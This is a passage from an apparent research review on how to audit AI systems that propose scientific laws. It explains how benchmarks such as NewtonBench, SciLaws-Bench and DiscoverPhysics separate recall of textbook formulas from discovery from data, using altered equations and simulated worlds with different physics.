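| All | 60 of 60 | 7 of 40 |

Observed coverage is 67 per cent. Coverage of the unrecalled laws, $c$, is 17.5 per cent, which is 82.5 points lower than coverage of the recalled laws. But three-quarters of the recalled laws are simple, compared with one-quarter of the unrecalled ones. If the unrecalled laws had the same mix as the recalled ones, their coverage would be $0.75\times40+0.25\times10$, or 32.5 per cent. The matched gap is therefore 67.5 points, and the other 15 points reflect the difference in complexity.

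At the same rates, the generator would have found 32.5 per cent of the 60 recalled laws without memory, or 19.5. Adding the seven others it found gives an estimate of 26.5 per cent for the whole set. Wei and colleagues use a similar method for benchmark questions. Where a model has probably memorized a question, they replace its result with a prediction of how it would have done otherwise. This combined method did best in many of the conditions they tried.

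Matching needs some unrecalled laws in every band, and the simplest band may have almost none. In the invented audit, the 40 per cent figure is based on ten laws, with a confidence interval of about 17 to 69 per cent. Xiao and Cheng had a similar problem when they compared models released before a benchmark with models released after it. The older models were so much weaker that the two groups overlapped little in ability, and for a set of school mathematics problems the estimated effect of exposure changed sign depending on how they averaged it.

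Length is also only part of what makes a law hard to find. Of two formulas with nine parts, one can be much harder to find if its data are noisy or cover a narrow range. *Excess Separability* proposes measuring a question's difficulty by the share of reference models that answer it correctly, using models that predate the benchmark or whose training text is known to be free of it. For laws, symbolic regression programs that never trained on text would make a natural panel, since they cannot recall anything. They would need noisy data or tight limits on computing time, because a panel that always succeeds cannot rank problems by difficulty, and the AI Feynman program solved all 100 of its textbook problems.

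Complexity probably doesn't explain everything, because Shojaee and colleagues found a gap between original and rearranged Feynman equations of the same size. A paired test makes a cleaner comparison by holding the problem fixed and changing only whether the remembered formula is right.

### Beating a published formula

Huang and colleagues report some results by recall tier, but they are not coverage figures. They come from the fixed-data test in SciLaws-Bench, in which models try to beat the best published formula. On tasks scored by prediction error $E$ on held-out data, the score is

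$$S=1-\frac12\,\frac{E_{\text{submitted}}}{E_{\text{published}}}$$

with a minimum of 0. Matching the published formula gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Huang and colleagues count a submission as better than the published formula if it scores above 0.52, which means cutting the error by more than 4 per cent, and as level if it scores within 0.02 of 0.5. The table compares the Canon tasks, which every model recalled, with the Moat tasks, which none did. The bottom row is what remains, including failed submissions.

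| Result | Average, Canon | Average, Moat | GPT-6, Canon | GPT-6, Moat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than published | 12% | 36% | 36% | 59% |
| Level with published | 49% | 16% | 45% | 17% |
| Worse than published | 39% | 48% | 18% | 24% |

Canon has only 11 tasks, so GPT-6's 36 per cent is four tasks and its 45 per cent is five.

The 36 per cent in the Moat column can't be used as $c$, because coverage requires a target law and these tasks have none. The published formula is only a baseline, and the models are prompted to minimise error measured against strong published formulas. Reciting the baseline perfectly would count as a hit in a rediscovery audit, but it doesn't count as a success here because it only matches the baseline.

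A model can beat the baseline without finding the true law. On a nuclear physics task, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist. Huang and colleagues also scored each formula against scientific requirements taken from the literature, such as staying positive or levelling off where it should. When they compared pairs of models on the same task, the formula that fitted better was also the more scientifically valid one in only 53.6 per cent of pairs, counting ties in validity as half. That is barely better than chance. The strength of the baseline also matters, because a weak published formula is easier to beat.

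The benchmark also scores fewer proposals than coverage does. It scores only the formula that the model finally submits, whereas coverage counts a hit if the right law appears anywhere among the generator's attempts. On the tasks with a single set of constants, Huang and colleagues also scored the candidates that each model had tried before submitting. GPT-5.4-mini's best candidate scored 0.14 higher on average than its submission, while for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 the difference was 0.03 to 0.04. Some models therefore propose considerably better formulas than they submit, and a theory generator whose proposals go on to a separate checking stage should get credit for those formulas.

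## Altering a known equation so that recall gives the wrong answer

An auditor can't learn how a generator uses data by testing it on a law it can recite. Altering the law avoids this problem. For example, the auditor can simulate planets under a gravity that falls off as $1/r^{1.5}$ instead of $1/r^2$. Reciting Newton's formula will then give the wrong answer, but a generator can still find the right one from the data.

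Researchers have altered equations mainly by solving them for a different variable, adding invented terms, changing exponents or operators, or modifying published formulas and then fitting them to real measurements.

### Solving for a different variable

The mildest method leaves the law true and changes only which quantity the generator has to predict. Shojaee and colleagues used it to make the 111 rearranged equations in LLM-SRBench, a set they call LSR-Transform. One of them starts from the average energy stored in a driven oscillator,

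$$E=\tfrac14\,m\,(\omega^2+\omega_0^2)\,x^2$$

where $m$ is the mass, $\omega$ the driving frequency, $\omega_0$ the natural frequency and $x$ the amplitude. Solving for the mass gives a formula that few textbooks print:

$$m=\frac{4E}{(\omega^2+\omega_0^2)\,x^2}$$

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect the 100 Feynman equations with their variables and descriptions.
2. Pick one input of an equation, such as the mass, to be the new output.
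3. Swap the two columns in the data table, so that mass becomes the output and energy an input.
4. Solve the equation for the new output with SymPy, a software library for algebra.
5. Discard the result if it has no analytic solution.
6. Remove any data rows that the new formula can't handle, for example because they put a negative number under a square root.
7. Have GPT-4o write a new description of the problem.

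One original can yield several problems, because each of its inputs can become the output.

This method takes little work because the auditor can reuse the old data, and it is safe because the law is still true, so the units stay consistent. But this means the published law also holds for the test data. A generator that has memorized it needs only some algebra to reach the target, and language models have become much better at algebra.

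Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *NewtonBench*, a benchmark of altered physical laws, and support it with a test. They gave five newer models the LSR-Transform descriptions without data, and the models found the right form for 29 to 35 per cent of the problems. The three older models in the original benchmark had done so for 2 to 7 per cent. GPT-4.1, the best of the newer models, solved 39 of the 111 problems, while the best method in the original benchmark had solved 35 with data, using the weaker GPT-4o-mini. An auditor who gave GPT-4.1 the data and measured coverage of 35 per cent would have no evidence that the data had helped.

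For example, another model, o4-mini, answered the oscillator problem by writing down the kinetic and potential energy of an oscillator, averaging them over a cycle and solving for the mass. This is closer to derivation than to recitation, since the model started from general facts about oscillators, but it still made the data unnecessary. Shojaee and colleagues excluded problems that a language model could solve without data, but this kind of filter gives little protection against a stronger model. The auditor would have to run the filter with the generator under test, and might then have few problems left.

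### Adding invented terms

Another approach keeps part of the textbook formula and adds terms that no textbook contains. LLM-SR used this approach in 2024 for its handmade oscillator and bacteria problems. In LLM-SRBench, Shojaee and colleagues extended it to a set of 128 problems called LSR-Synth, with 43 in physics, 36 in chemistry, 25 in materials science and 24 in biology.

The researchers chose a type of problem in each field, such as reaction rates in chemistry. GPT-4o listed terms that scientists commonly use for that problem and made up some new ones, and the procedure combined terms from both lists into an equation. A numerical solver then checked that the equation gave usable values, and GPT-4o judged whether it was new. Two experts then checked the equations and plots of the resulting data for plausibility.

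For a chemical with concentration $A$, the usual terms for the reaction rate include $-kA$ and $-kA^2$. One of the invented terms is

$$\frac{kA^2}{1+\beta A^4}$$

which grows like $kA^2$ at low concentrations but shrinks again at high ones. A generator can recall the usual terms, but it has to get this one from the data or by a lucky guess.

Zheng and colleagues object that synthetic equations like these correspond to nothing in nature. This matters for an audit because a good theory generator should use its scientific knowledge to decide which formulas to try first. If GPT-4o made up the extra term, knowledge of chemistry helps little in finding it, and the test mostly measures curve fitting. A generator could do badly on it and still be good at finding real laws.

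Invented terms can also be hard to identify even when the predictions are good, evidently because many wrong formulas fit the data almost as well as the right one. On the materials science problems, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini predicted the test data to within 10 per cent in 88 per cent of cases but found the right form of the equation in only 20 per cent.

Data from outside the original range can help to separate them. Zhao and colleagues report errors for the two LLM-SR oscillators as a share of the variance in the data. On the first, the formula from PySR, a symbolic regression program that doesn't use a language model, looked nearly perfect within the range, with an error of 0.09 per cent. Outside the range, its error was 31 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent for LLM-SR.

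In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues found a best score of 31.5 per cent structural recovery on LSR-Transform. On LSR-Synth, the best scores were 28 per cent in materials science, 25 per cent in biology, 11 per cent in chemistry and 10 per cent in physics. Their introduction gives 28.1 per cent as the best score on all of LSR-Synth, but their results table lists that figure for materials science alone.

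Methods have since improved, at least in predictive fit. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that their system, A-SR, predicted the data to within 1 per cent on an average of 48 per cent of LSR-Synth problems, compared with 26 per cent for the best earlier method. Both used the small model Llama-3.1-8B. These figures can't be compared with the 31.5 per cent, because they don't measure whether the formulas had the right form. They are also somewhat inflated, since the measure ignores the worst 5 per cent of predictions and the scores average results on training and validation data.

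### Changing exponents and operators

Changing an exponent or operator makes the published form wrong while usually keeping the familiar variables. Zheng and colleagues built NewtonBench this way from 12 laws, including Newton's law of gravitation, Coulomb's law, Snell's law, Hooke's law and the law of radioactive decay. They treated each equation as a tree of operators, variables and numbers, and changed it a little at a time, for instance by turning a multiplication into an addition. One or two changes make an easy law. One or two more make a medium law, and another one or two make a hard one. For gravity, one such chain is

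$$\frac{Gm_1m_2}{r^2}\;\to\;\frac{G'm_1m_2}{r^{1.5}}\;\to\;\frac{G'(m_1m_2)^2}{r^{1.5}}\;\to\;\frac{G'(m_1+m_2)^2}{r^{1.5}}$$

With three chains for each of the 12 laws and three altered laws in each chain, the total is 108.

Changing an exponent can make the units of an equation inconsistent. In Newton's law of gravitation, $G$ is in newton metres squared per kilogram squared, which gives a force in newtons when the denominator is $r^2$. When Zheng and colleagues change the denominator to $r^{1.5}$, they keep the force in newtons by replacing $G$ with a new constant $G'$, in newton metres to the power 1.5 per kilogram squared. They therefore chose only laws with a constant whose units could be adjusted this way.

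They then used each altered law in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest, the generator picks values for the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the force. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system. In a task on the speed of sound, for example, the generator might choose the properties of a gas, its temperature and the distance $d$ to a wall, but see only the time $t$ that an echo takes to return. The prompt gives the formula $t=2d/v$, so the generator can calculate the speed $v$ and work out how it depends on the gas. The more complex of these two settings adds more steps of this kind. A generator gets up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 sets of inputs in each.

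This method's main advantage is that recall alone fails. Zheng and colleagues prompted three models, including GPT-4.1, to state the altered laws without data, and all three scored zero, even when the prompt included a warning that the law was not the usual one. In one example with the warning, GPT-4.1 answered that gravity fell with the cube of the distance, but the correct answer was the medium law in the chain above. A generator with many attempts could still find some of the easy laws by trying likely exponents.

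Recall can also mislead a model that has access to experiments. In one run on an altered law of heat transfer, a model submitted the textbook formula $Q=mc\,\Delta T$, giving as its reason that this was the most widely recognised form. An ordinary rediscovery audit would have marked that answer correct.

The drawback is that arbitrary changes can produce laws that make little physical sense. Zheng and colleagues sorted their altered laws by plausibility. Of the 108, 70 break no basic physical principle, 14 break a symmetry that a fundamental force should have, and 24 have worse defects. One of the 14 makes gravity depend on only one of the two masses, so the two bodies can't in general pull on each other equally. One of the 24 is

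$$Q=\frac{c'}{m\,(\Delta T)^{2.5}}$$

which requires an infinite amount of heat to leave an object's temperature unchanged. A generator with good physical judgment would consider such a formula very unlikely and might try it last, so a miss here could be a sign of good sense. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by using only the 70 plausible laws.

Even a plausible change to an equation can conflict with other physics the generator has learned. For example, changing the equation for the gravitational force between two masses would also change tides, the motion of falling bodies and the shapes of orbits, so an auditor may need to simulate a whole world with different physics to keep them consistent.

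### Kepler's third law under a different gravity

The easy gravity law above leads to an altered version of Kepler's third law. Let a planet of mass $m$ move in a circle of radius $a$ around a star of mass $M$, with period $T$. (The circle matters, because under this force other orbits don't generally close up into a fixed ellipse.) Gravity has to supply exactly the force that keeps the planet on the circle:

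$$\frac{G'Mm}{a^{1.5}}=\frac{4\pi^2ma}{T^2}$$

The planet's mass cancels, and rearranging gives

$$T^2=\frac{4\pi^2a^{2.5}}{G'M},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\propto a^{1.25}$$

With Newton's $r^2$, the same steps give the usual $T \propto a^{1.5}$. If the auditor chooses $G'$ so that Earth's year is unchanged, then $T=a^{1.25}$ under the altered law, with $T$ in years and $a$ in multiples of Earth's distance from the Sun. Jupiter's year drops from 11.9 to 7.9 Earth years, and Saturn's from 29.5 to 16.8.

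| Planet | $a$ | Altered $T$ | Textbook $T$ | $a^3/T^2$, altered | $a^5/T^4$, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.305 | 0.241 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.667 | 0.615 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.693 | 1.881 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 7.85 | 11.86 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 16.77 | 29.47 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

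A generator that reproduces Kepler's law now gives the wrong period for every planet except Earth. Fitting a constant, as in $T=c\,a^{1.5}$, doesn't correct the formula. If $c$ is chosen to match Saturn, the predicted year for Mercury is less than half the correct length. For any value of $c$, the formula is off by 38 per cent or more for at least one of the six planets, far more than any reasonable measurement error.

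BACON's rule of thumb still works on the altered data, but it takes longer. The quantity $a^3/T^2$, which was constant for the real planets, now rises with distance, while $a/T$ falls. Multiplying the two gives $a^4/T^3$, which still rises. Multiplying by $a/T$ again gives $a^5/T^4$, which is constant, and this is the altered law in another form. A generator that suspects a power law can also still use the shortcut, since Jupiter and Saturn alone give an exponent of 1.25.

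A generator that recognises the real distances might treat the wrong periods as errors in the data. The auditor would do better to invent a planetary system around another star and omit anything that identifies it with ours.

### NewtonBench results from 2025

Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models on the altered laws. They used a language model to judge structural recovery and ran everything four times. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, for four of the models when they had no tool for running code.

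| Model | Easy law, alone | Hard law, alone | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
| o4-mini | 88.9 | 52.8 | 47.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

Unlike GPT-4.1, the top three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-5 did almost as well on hard laws as on easy ones when it could measure the law directly. Its score dropped much more when it had to disentangle the law from a complex system, so altering the law was not its main obstacle. The other models' scores fell as the laws got harder, but this doesn't measure the effect of losing recall, because the hard laws are both more complicated and further from the originals.

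PySR is a useful comparison because it has no memorized laws to recall. Zheng and colleagues ran it on the tasks where the law appears by itself. It did about as well as the non-reasoning models, or better, but found the right form less often than every reasoning model. The reasoning models' scores on altered laws are therefore good evidence that they can work out a formula from data they chose themselves.

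This ability was fragile in 2025. Zheng and colleagues added random noise to the measurements given to GPT-5-mini, and even at the lowest level, 0.0001, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 per cent. Accuracy kept falling as the noise increased, although the predictive fit stayed roughly the same. If the noise was proportional to the measurements, the lowest level was far too small to hide the difference between exponents of 1.5 and 2. GPT-5-mini may have been searching for exact numerical patterns, which a little noise destroys.

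Giving the models a tool for running code had mixed effects. GPT-4.1's overall score rose from 5.8 to 18.9 per cent, probably because it no longer had to do arithmetic unaided. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6 to 40.9 per cent. GPT-5 fell from 75.9 to 73.3 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models use the tool to fit an adequate formula and then stop looking for a better one. In support, they found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer words such as "alternatively" and "what if" once it had the tool, though they call this evidence suggestive and not causal. An auditor's coverage figure therefore applies to a generator together with its tools.

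All of these models have newer successors, so the scores say more about how the test behaves than about what current systems can do.

### Modifying published formulas and fitting them to real data

SciLaws-Bench, by Huang and colleagues, is more realistic. Each of its 118 problems has a simulator that runs on an altered version of a published formula, with constants and noise taken from real measurements. The generator starts with no data and has to query the simulator to get any.

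Huang and colleagues first choose which published formula to alter. They fit each candidate to the real data and examine the residuals, the differences between the measurements and the formula's predictions. Some formulas leave a pattern in the residuals, for example by always predicting values that are too low at high temperatures. For each candidate, they estimate how much of the variation in the residuals comes from such patterns, then pick the formula with the lowest share, which may not be the one with the smallest errors overall.

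Several AI agents then suggest changes to the formula's structure. For example, an agent might change a formula that predicts how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake by adding a term for the energy that seismic waves lose as they travel through rock. Huang and colleagues discard suggestions that don't run, fit the data badly or violate known scientific constraints. A separate judge then picks the hidden law from the rest based on simplicity, plausibility and consistency with the source papers, without considering fit again.

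Next they fit the constants of the hidden law to the real data and use the new residuals to make noise. They first subtract any local trend. If they left it in, the simulator's average output would be the hidden law plus an unexplained bump, and a generator that found the hidden law exactly would see it fail in places. When the generator asks for a measurement at input $x$, the simulator draws one of the remaining residuals $\varepsilon$ at random from real data points with similar inputs. It scales the residual by a factor $\alpha$ and returns

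$$y=F(x)+\alpha\,\varepsilon(x),\qquad \alpha=\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1-0.9}{0.9}\cdot\frac{v_F}{v_\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

where $F$ is the hidden law, $v_F$ is the variance of its output and $v_\varepsilon$ is the variance of the residuals. (For quantities that span many orders of magnitude, the simulator does this with logarithms.) The factor can shrink the noise but never increase it. If the two variances are equal, $\alpha$ is one third, and the law then accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the output. The noise therefore has a realistic shape, but fields with very noisy data become easier than they are in real life.

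The number of queries also depends on the size of the real data set. The generator gets ten rounds. In a problem with 800 rows of training data, it can measure 80 different inputs per round, up to three times each. Over the whole run it can therefore try about as many different inputs as the original data set had rows, so the important factor is which inputs it chooses.

Altered laws of this kind look much more like what a scientist might really find than a formula with a random exponent does. They are also laborious to make, and their plausibility has a cost, because someone may already have published a plausible extension of a known formula. In one SciLaws-Bench problem, the hidden law relates a crystal's refractive index $n$ to the wavelength of light $\lambda$:

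$$n^2=A+\frac{B}{\lambda^2-C}+D\lambda^2$$

GPT-5.5 recovered the full formula. It tried several standard formulas, found that the version without $D\lambda^2$ did better than some others, and added that term as a correction for infrared light. But the full formula is already a common way to describe optical crystals such as beta barium borate, so GPT-5.5 may have worked out the extra term from the data, recalled it, or both.

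Using AI agents to suggest the changes could add a similar problem. If the agents are related to the generator under test, the generator may favor the same changes and try them early. Using agents from a different developer would reduce this risk, though models trained on the same literature may still suggest similar changes.

### Checks on an altered law

An altered law can be too hard, too easy or impossible to identify, so the auditor should check it before using it.

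**Units.** The two sides of the altered equation must still have the same units. Zheng and colleagues ensure this by changing the units of the constant, but those units can reveal the altered law. In the altered Kepler problem, $G'M$ has units of $\mathrm{m^{2.5}/s^2}$. If the prompt includes these units, the generator can derive $T=C\,a^{1.25}/\sqrt{G'M}$ without any data, using the same dimensional analysis that yields Kepler's third law from $GM$. The auditor should therefore leave the constant out of the prompt or give its value without units. The NewtonBench prompt that Zheng and colleagues print for altered gravity avoids this problem by listing only the two masses and the distance.

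**Solvability.** The law must give finite, real values wherever the generator can measure it, and it must be possible to find the law from the permitted measurements. Zheng and colleagues offer a proof that every NewtonBench task is solvable, but it makes the strong assumptions that there is no noise, that the law belongs to a finite list of possible forms, and that a finite set of inputs distinguishes all the forms on the list from one another. Under these assumptions, the generator need only measure at those inputs and rule out the forms that don't match. The proof doesn't show that 200 measurements are enough, or that the search would finish in a reasonable time.

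A practical way to test whether the data are sufficient to recover an altered law is to give them to a program that cannot recall anything. On the altered laws for the speed of sound, PySR, one such program, found the right form in 83 per cent of attempts at easy laws, 25 per cent at medium laws and none at hard ones. A success shows that the data are sufficient, but a failure does not show that they are insufficient, because GPT-4.1-mini with a code tool solved a quarter of the hard tasks that PySR could not.

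The altered data must rule out the published law. To check this, the auditor can fit that law to the data with its constants free and compare the remaining error with the noise. With all six planets, the published law is off by at least 38 per cent for at least one planet, whatever constant is chosen, which is easily enough to rule it out. If the generator saw only Venus and Earth, a well-chosen constant would bring the law within about 4 per cent of both, and noise of 5 per cent would hide the difference.

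The same thing can happen with an invented term. With $\beta=1$, the reaction term $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$ differs from the textbook $kA^2$ by less than 1 per cent when the concentration $A$ is below 0.3, but by half when it is 1. A generator given only data from dilute solutions could therefore reasonably infer the textbook formula.

Some alterations don't change a law's form, because they only change the value of a constant. One of the easy NewtonBench laws raises the decay constant $\lambda$ in the law of radioactive decay to the power 1.5. This changes the form if $\lambda$ is an input. If $\lambda$ were a hidden constant, the textbook formula would still fit perfectly, with $\lambda^{1.5}$ as its decay constant.

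The data should also rule out simple formulas other than the true law. In a SciLaws-Bench problem about atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1958 to 2026, the hidden law was an exponential curve with a constant added. GPT-5.5 fitted such a curve but submitted a quadratic, and the judge gave it little credit. An exponential can stay within about 1.3 parts per million of that quadratic over the whole period, while the concentration rises by about 113, so noisy measurements could easily fit both formulas. The two curves would eventually separate outside this period, but the simulator only accepted dates within it.

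**Recall.** Finally, the altered law must not be one that the generator already knows. The recall test used by Huang and colleagues covers the published formulas, so an auditor would have to repeat it for the altered ones. Even that may not be enough, because the data can trigger recall. One easy alteration in NewtonBench changes a minus sign to a plus in the Bose–Einstein distribution, which describes one class of quantum particles:

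$$\frac{1}{e^{C\omega/T}-1}\;\to\;\frac{1}{e^{C'\omega/T}+1}$$

The result has the form of the Fermi–Dirac distribution, which describes the other class of particles and is just as famous. Another alteration removes a factor from the formula for the speed of sound, which gives the version Newton derived before Laplace corrected it. A model asked for the altered laws without data might not produce either, but given a few measurements it could easily recognise both.

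A model can also memorize an altered law once it is published. Zheng and colleagues printed all 108 of their altered laws and released the code, so models trained since then may have learned them along with the originals. An auditor testing such a model should make new alterations and keep them private until the audit is over.

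## Testing in simulated worlds with different physics

Altering an equation makes the remembered formula wrong, but the prompt still reveals much about the answer. In NewtonBench, the prompt for altered gravity names two masses and the distance between them and asks for a formula for the force. This provides two hints that a scientist facing an unknown phenomenon would lack. It identifies the quantities that matter, and it makes a small change to Newton's formula a sensible first guess.

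An auditor can remove both by altering a world instead of an equation. The generator is placed in a simulation where objects move by hidden rules, and it has to decide what to measure, which quantities affect the motion and whether the cause is something it can't see. *PhysGym*, a 2025 benchmark of 97 physics problems, partly does this and lets the auditor control how much the wording reveals. But as Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiscoverPhysics*, *PhysGym* still supplies named variables and requires a formula that connects them.

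### Finding a law from moving particles

Wiemann and colleagues built 22 small worlds, each with its own law of motion, and published 11 of them. A simulator calculates the force that each particle $j$ exerts on each particle $i$:

$$\mathbf{F}_{i\leftarrow j}=F(r_{ij},\mathbf{q}_i,\mathbf{q}_j,t)\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the distance between the particles, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{ij}$ is the direction of the line joining them, and $t$ is time. The charges $\mathbf{q}$ are the properties that determine how strongly a particle produces or responds to the force, so mass counts as a charge.

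The world's designer can change any part of this. In one public world the force is screened, so it dies away exponentially at long range. In another, its strength oscillates, so attraction turns into repulsion and back. One world has ten invisible particles that pull on the visible ones, and another has three kinds of particle that look the same but exert different forces, one of them repulsive. Two more worlds add a push from space itself, either in a fixed direction or outwards from the centre.

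The prompt tells the generator that the laws may differ from ours, but not how. In each round of experiments, the generator chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them. In some worlds it also sets their charges, which have neutral names such as $p_1$ and $p_2$. The simulator returns positions and velocities, with noise of about 5 per cent on the positions. The generator can also propose a law and have a standard routine fit its constants. After at most 16 rounds, it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts the motion.

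The choice of experiments strongly affects whether a generator finds the correct law. In the screened world, the force falls off roughly as $1/r^{1.5}$ at a distance of 1.5 units but as $1/r^{3.1}$ at 5 units. A generator that keeps its particles close to the source will collect data that look like an ordinary power law. DeepSeek-R1 submitted exactly $1/r^{1.5}$ in one run and failed.

Recall can still help, because screened forces, dark matter and the ether are well-known ideas in physics, and two of the public worlds are close to textbook cases, with forces of $1/r$ and $1/r^2$. But the prompt doesn't indicate which idea applies, so the generator has to infer that from the data.

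Wiemann and colleagues score each submission on prediction and explanation. The prediction error is the submitted program's mean squared error on new test particles, divided by the variance of the true paths. To score the explanation, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, compares the written account with a rubric the researchers wrote for that world. In the screened world, for example, an explanation gets full marks only if it includes the exponential decay, a screening length between about 1 and 4 (the true value is 2) and the correct roles for $p_1$ and $p_2$. A submission passes if its prediction error is below 0.1 and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

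They gave eleven models five attempts at each world. These seven passed at least one:

| Model | Mean explanation score | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
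| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The last two columns are close to coverage at $k=1$ and $k=5$, with a stricter rule for what counts as a hit. According to the abstract, the strongest agents pass half of the worlds, but only Claude Opus 4.7 does, and only with five attempts. GPT-5.5 predicted the motion more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds.

The rubrics can also lead the judge to reject a law that may be right. One world uses fractional gravity, which replaces the usual operator $-\nabla^2$ in the equation for the gravitational potential with $(-\nabla^2)^{\alpha}$. Qwen3.5 submitted a plain inverse-square law with a constant of about 0.16, and its predictions were almost perfect. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it did not mention the fractional operator. But in two dimensions, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant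 of $1/2\pi$, or 0.159. If this world uses that value, as the fit suggests, Qwen3.5 found the correct law and failed because it described the law differently.

### Noticing a change without a warning

The generator in DiscoverPhysics is told that there is a law to find and that it may be strange. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, removed that hint too. They put models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned.

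The room comes in 15 versions. One has ordinary physics and serves as a control, and each of the others changes one law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly. In another, two balls swap colours when they touch, and in a third, a red ball drifts north except for ten seconds after a push or throw. The models have up to 100 turns, in which they can push, throw and carry objects and build apparatus such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

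A language model checks whether each report states the changed law correctly, including when and to what it applies. It separately checks whether the experiments support the report's claims. Yang and colleagues count a discovery only if the report passes both checks. Their percentages correspond to three runs per scene, or 42 runs per model in the altered scenes and three in the ordinary one. The table converts the percentages for six of the 12 models into numbers of runs.

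| Model | Correct law (of 42) | Supported report (of 42) | Both (of 42) | Rejected in ordinary scene (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 41 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra was the only model of the 12 to make a discovery. The first column of results is the relevant one for a coverage audit, because a later stage can test the proposals, and Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra in that column. The support scores deserve some caution because the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, and Yang and colleagues used no human raters.

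The 12 models stated the law correctly in 25 of their 504 runs in altered scenes, or about 5 per cent. They probably noticed that something was odd more often, but Yang and colleagues did not score noticing separately. Many of GPT-6 Astra's reports were accurate but incomplete. In one, it found that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the force depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. In the scene with the northward drift, Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the red ball start moving again by itself and carried on with the tests it had already planned. GPT-6 Astra saw the same thing, put off its next test to investigate, and found the law.

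The ordinary scene tests whether a model gets hits by reporting strange laws everywhere. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports from this scene (36 per cent), either for claiming a change that wasn't there or for giving an unsupported explanation of normal behaviour. The rejection rate is therefore an upper limit on false alarms, and three runs per model are too few to tell much about any particular model's rate. In one rejected report, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a decorative grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a different starting speed could explain the difference.

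Yang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-6 Astra did badly because it didn't know what to look for. They gave it a discovery task, told it that the room might have unusual rules, and added a clue for each scene. It then stated the correct law in 13 of the 42 runs, up from 8. Most runs still failed, and the five extra successes could easily be chance. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help either, because GPT-6 Astra usually stopped after about 40.

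### A law with no textbook version

The laws in these two benchmarks mostly use familiar quantities such as force, mass and speed. *UltraDiscovery* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented world with a law that has no counterpart in physics textbooks. The world consists of five derelict spaceships with 36 visible objects, including feeders, printers and beacons, and 11 instruments that record what the objects do.

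A short introduction teaches the generator that every object is a separate individual that works at its own rate, which is true of the introduction's examples but false nearly everywhere else. Objects with the same hidden label are one individual, even if they are on different ships, and each individual can act only once per unit of time. A printer and a beacon that share a label therefore take turns. Some maintenance actions change an object's label, which moves it into a different group. The world resets every 24 units of time, just after scheduled maintenance has merged the objects into nine groups and left most objects idle. The generator has to explain this stall and predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never seen.

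The objects do five kinds of work, spread across the ships, and the records of each kind fit a plausible local explanation. Two printers that never run together might share a power supply, and two beacons that are never active together might share a radio channel. The hidden label explains both patterns, but the generator can only detect this by comparing evidence from different kinds of work.

Li and colleagues checked that a model could not reach the answer by recall. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol everything a generator has before its first observation, including all the names and the final question, and it made no exact prediction in 120 attempts. They also asked it to guess the world's rules from the vocabulary alone, and none of its 60 replies stated any of the seven rules they were looking for. This cold-recall test for an invented law gives much better assurance than the claim that the law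 is new. But it covers only one model, and Li and colleagues have since published the full rules, as Zheng and colleagues did for NewtonBench.

Li and colleagues then ran eleven models with 200 actions per run. When the models had to work out the hidden structure for themselves, they rejected the taught rule in their notes in 46 per cent of runs on average, but none proposed the hidden label. The researchers tested Claude Fable 5.1 separately, in Anthropic's own coding software, and it came closer. In five of eight such runs, it replaced the taught variables with ones of the right kind, though it never proposed the label either.

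The difference between rejecting a rule and replacing it matters in an audit because coverage counts only the theories a generator proposes. A generator may correctly report that no known theory fits the data but fail to propose a theory that does.

### The price of a whole world

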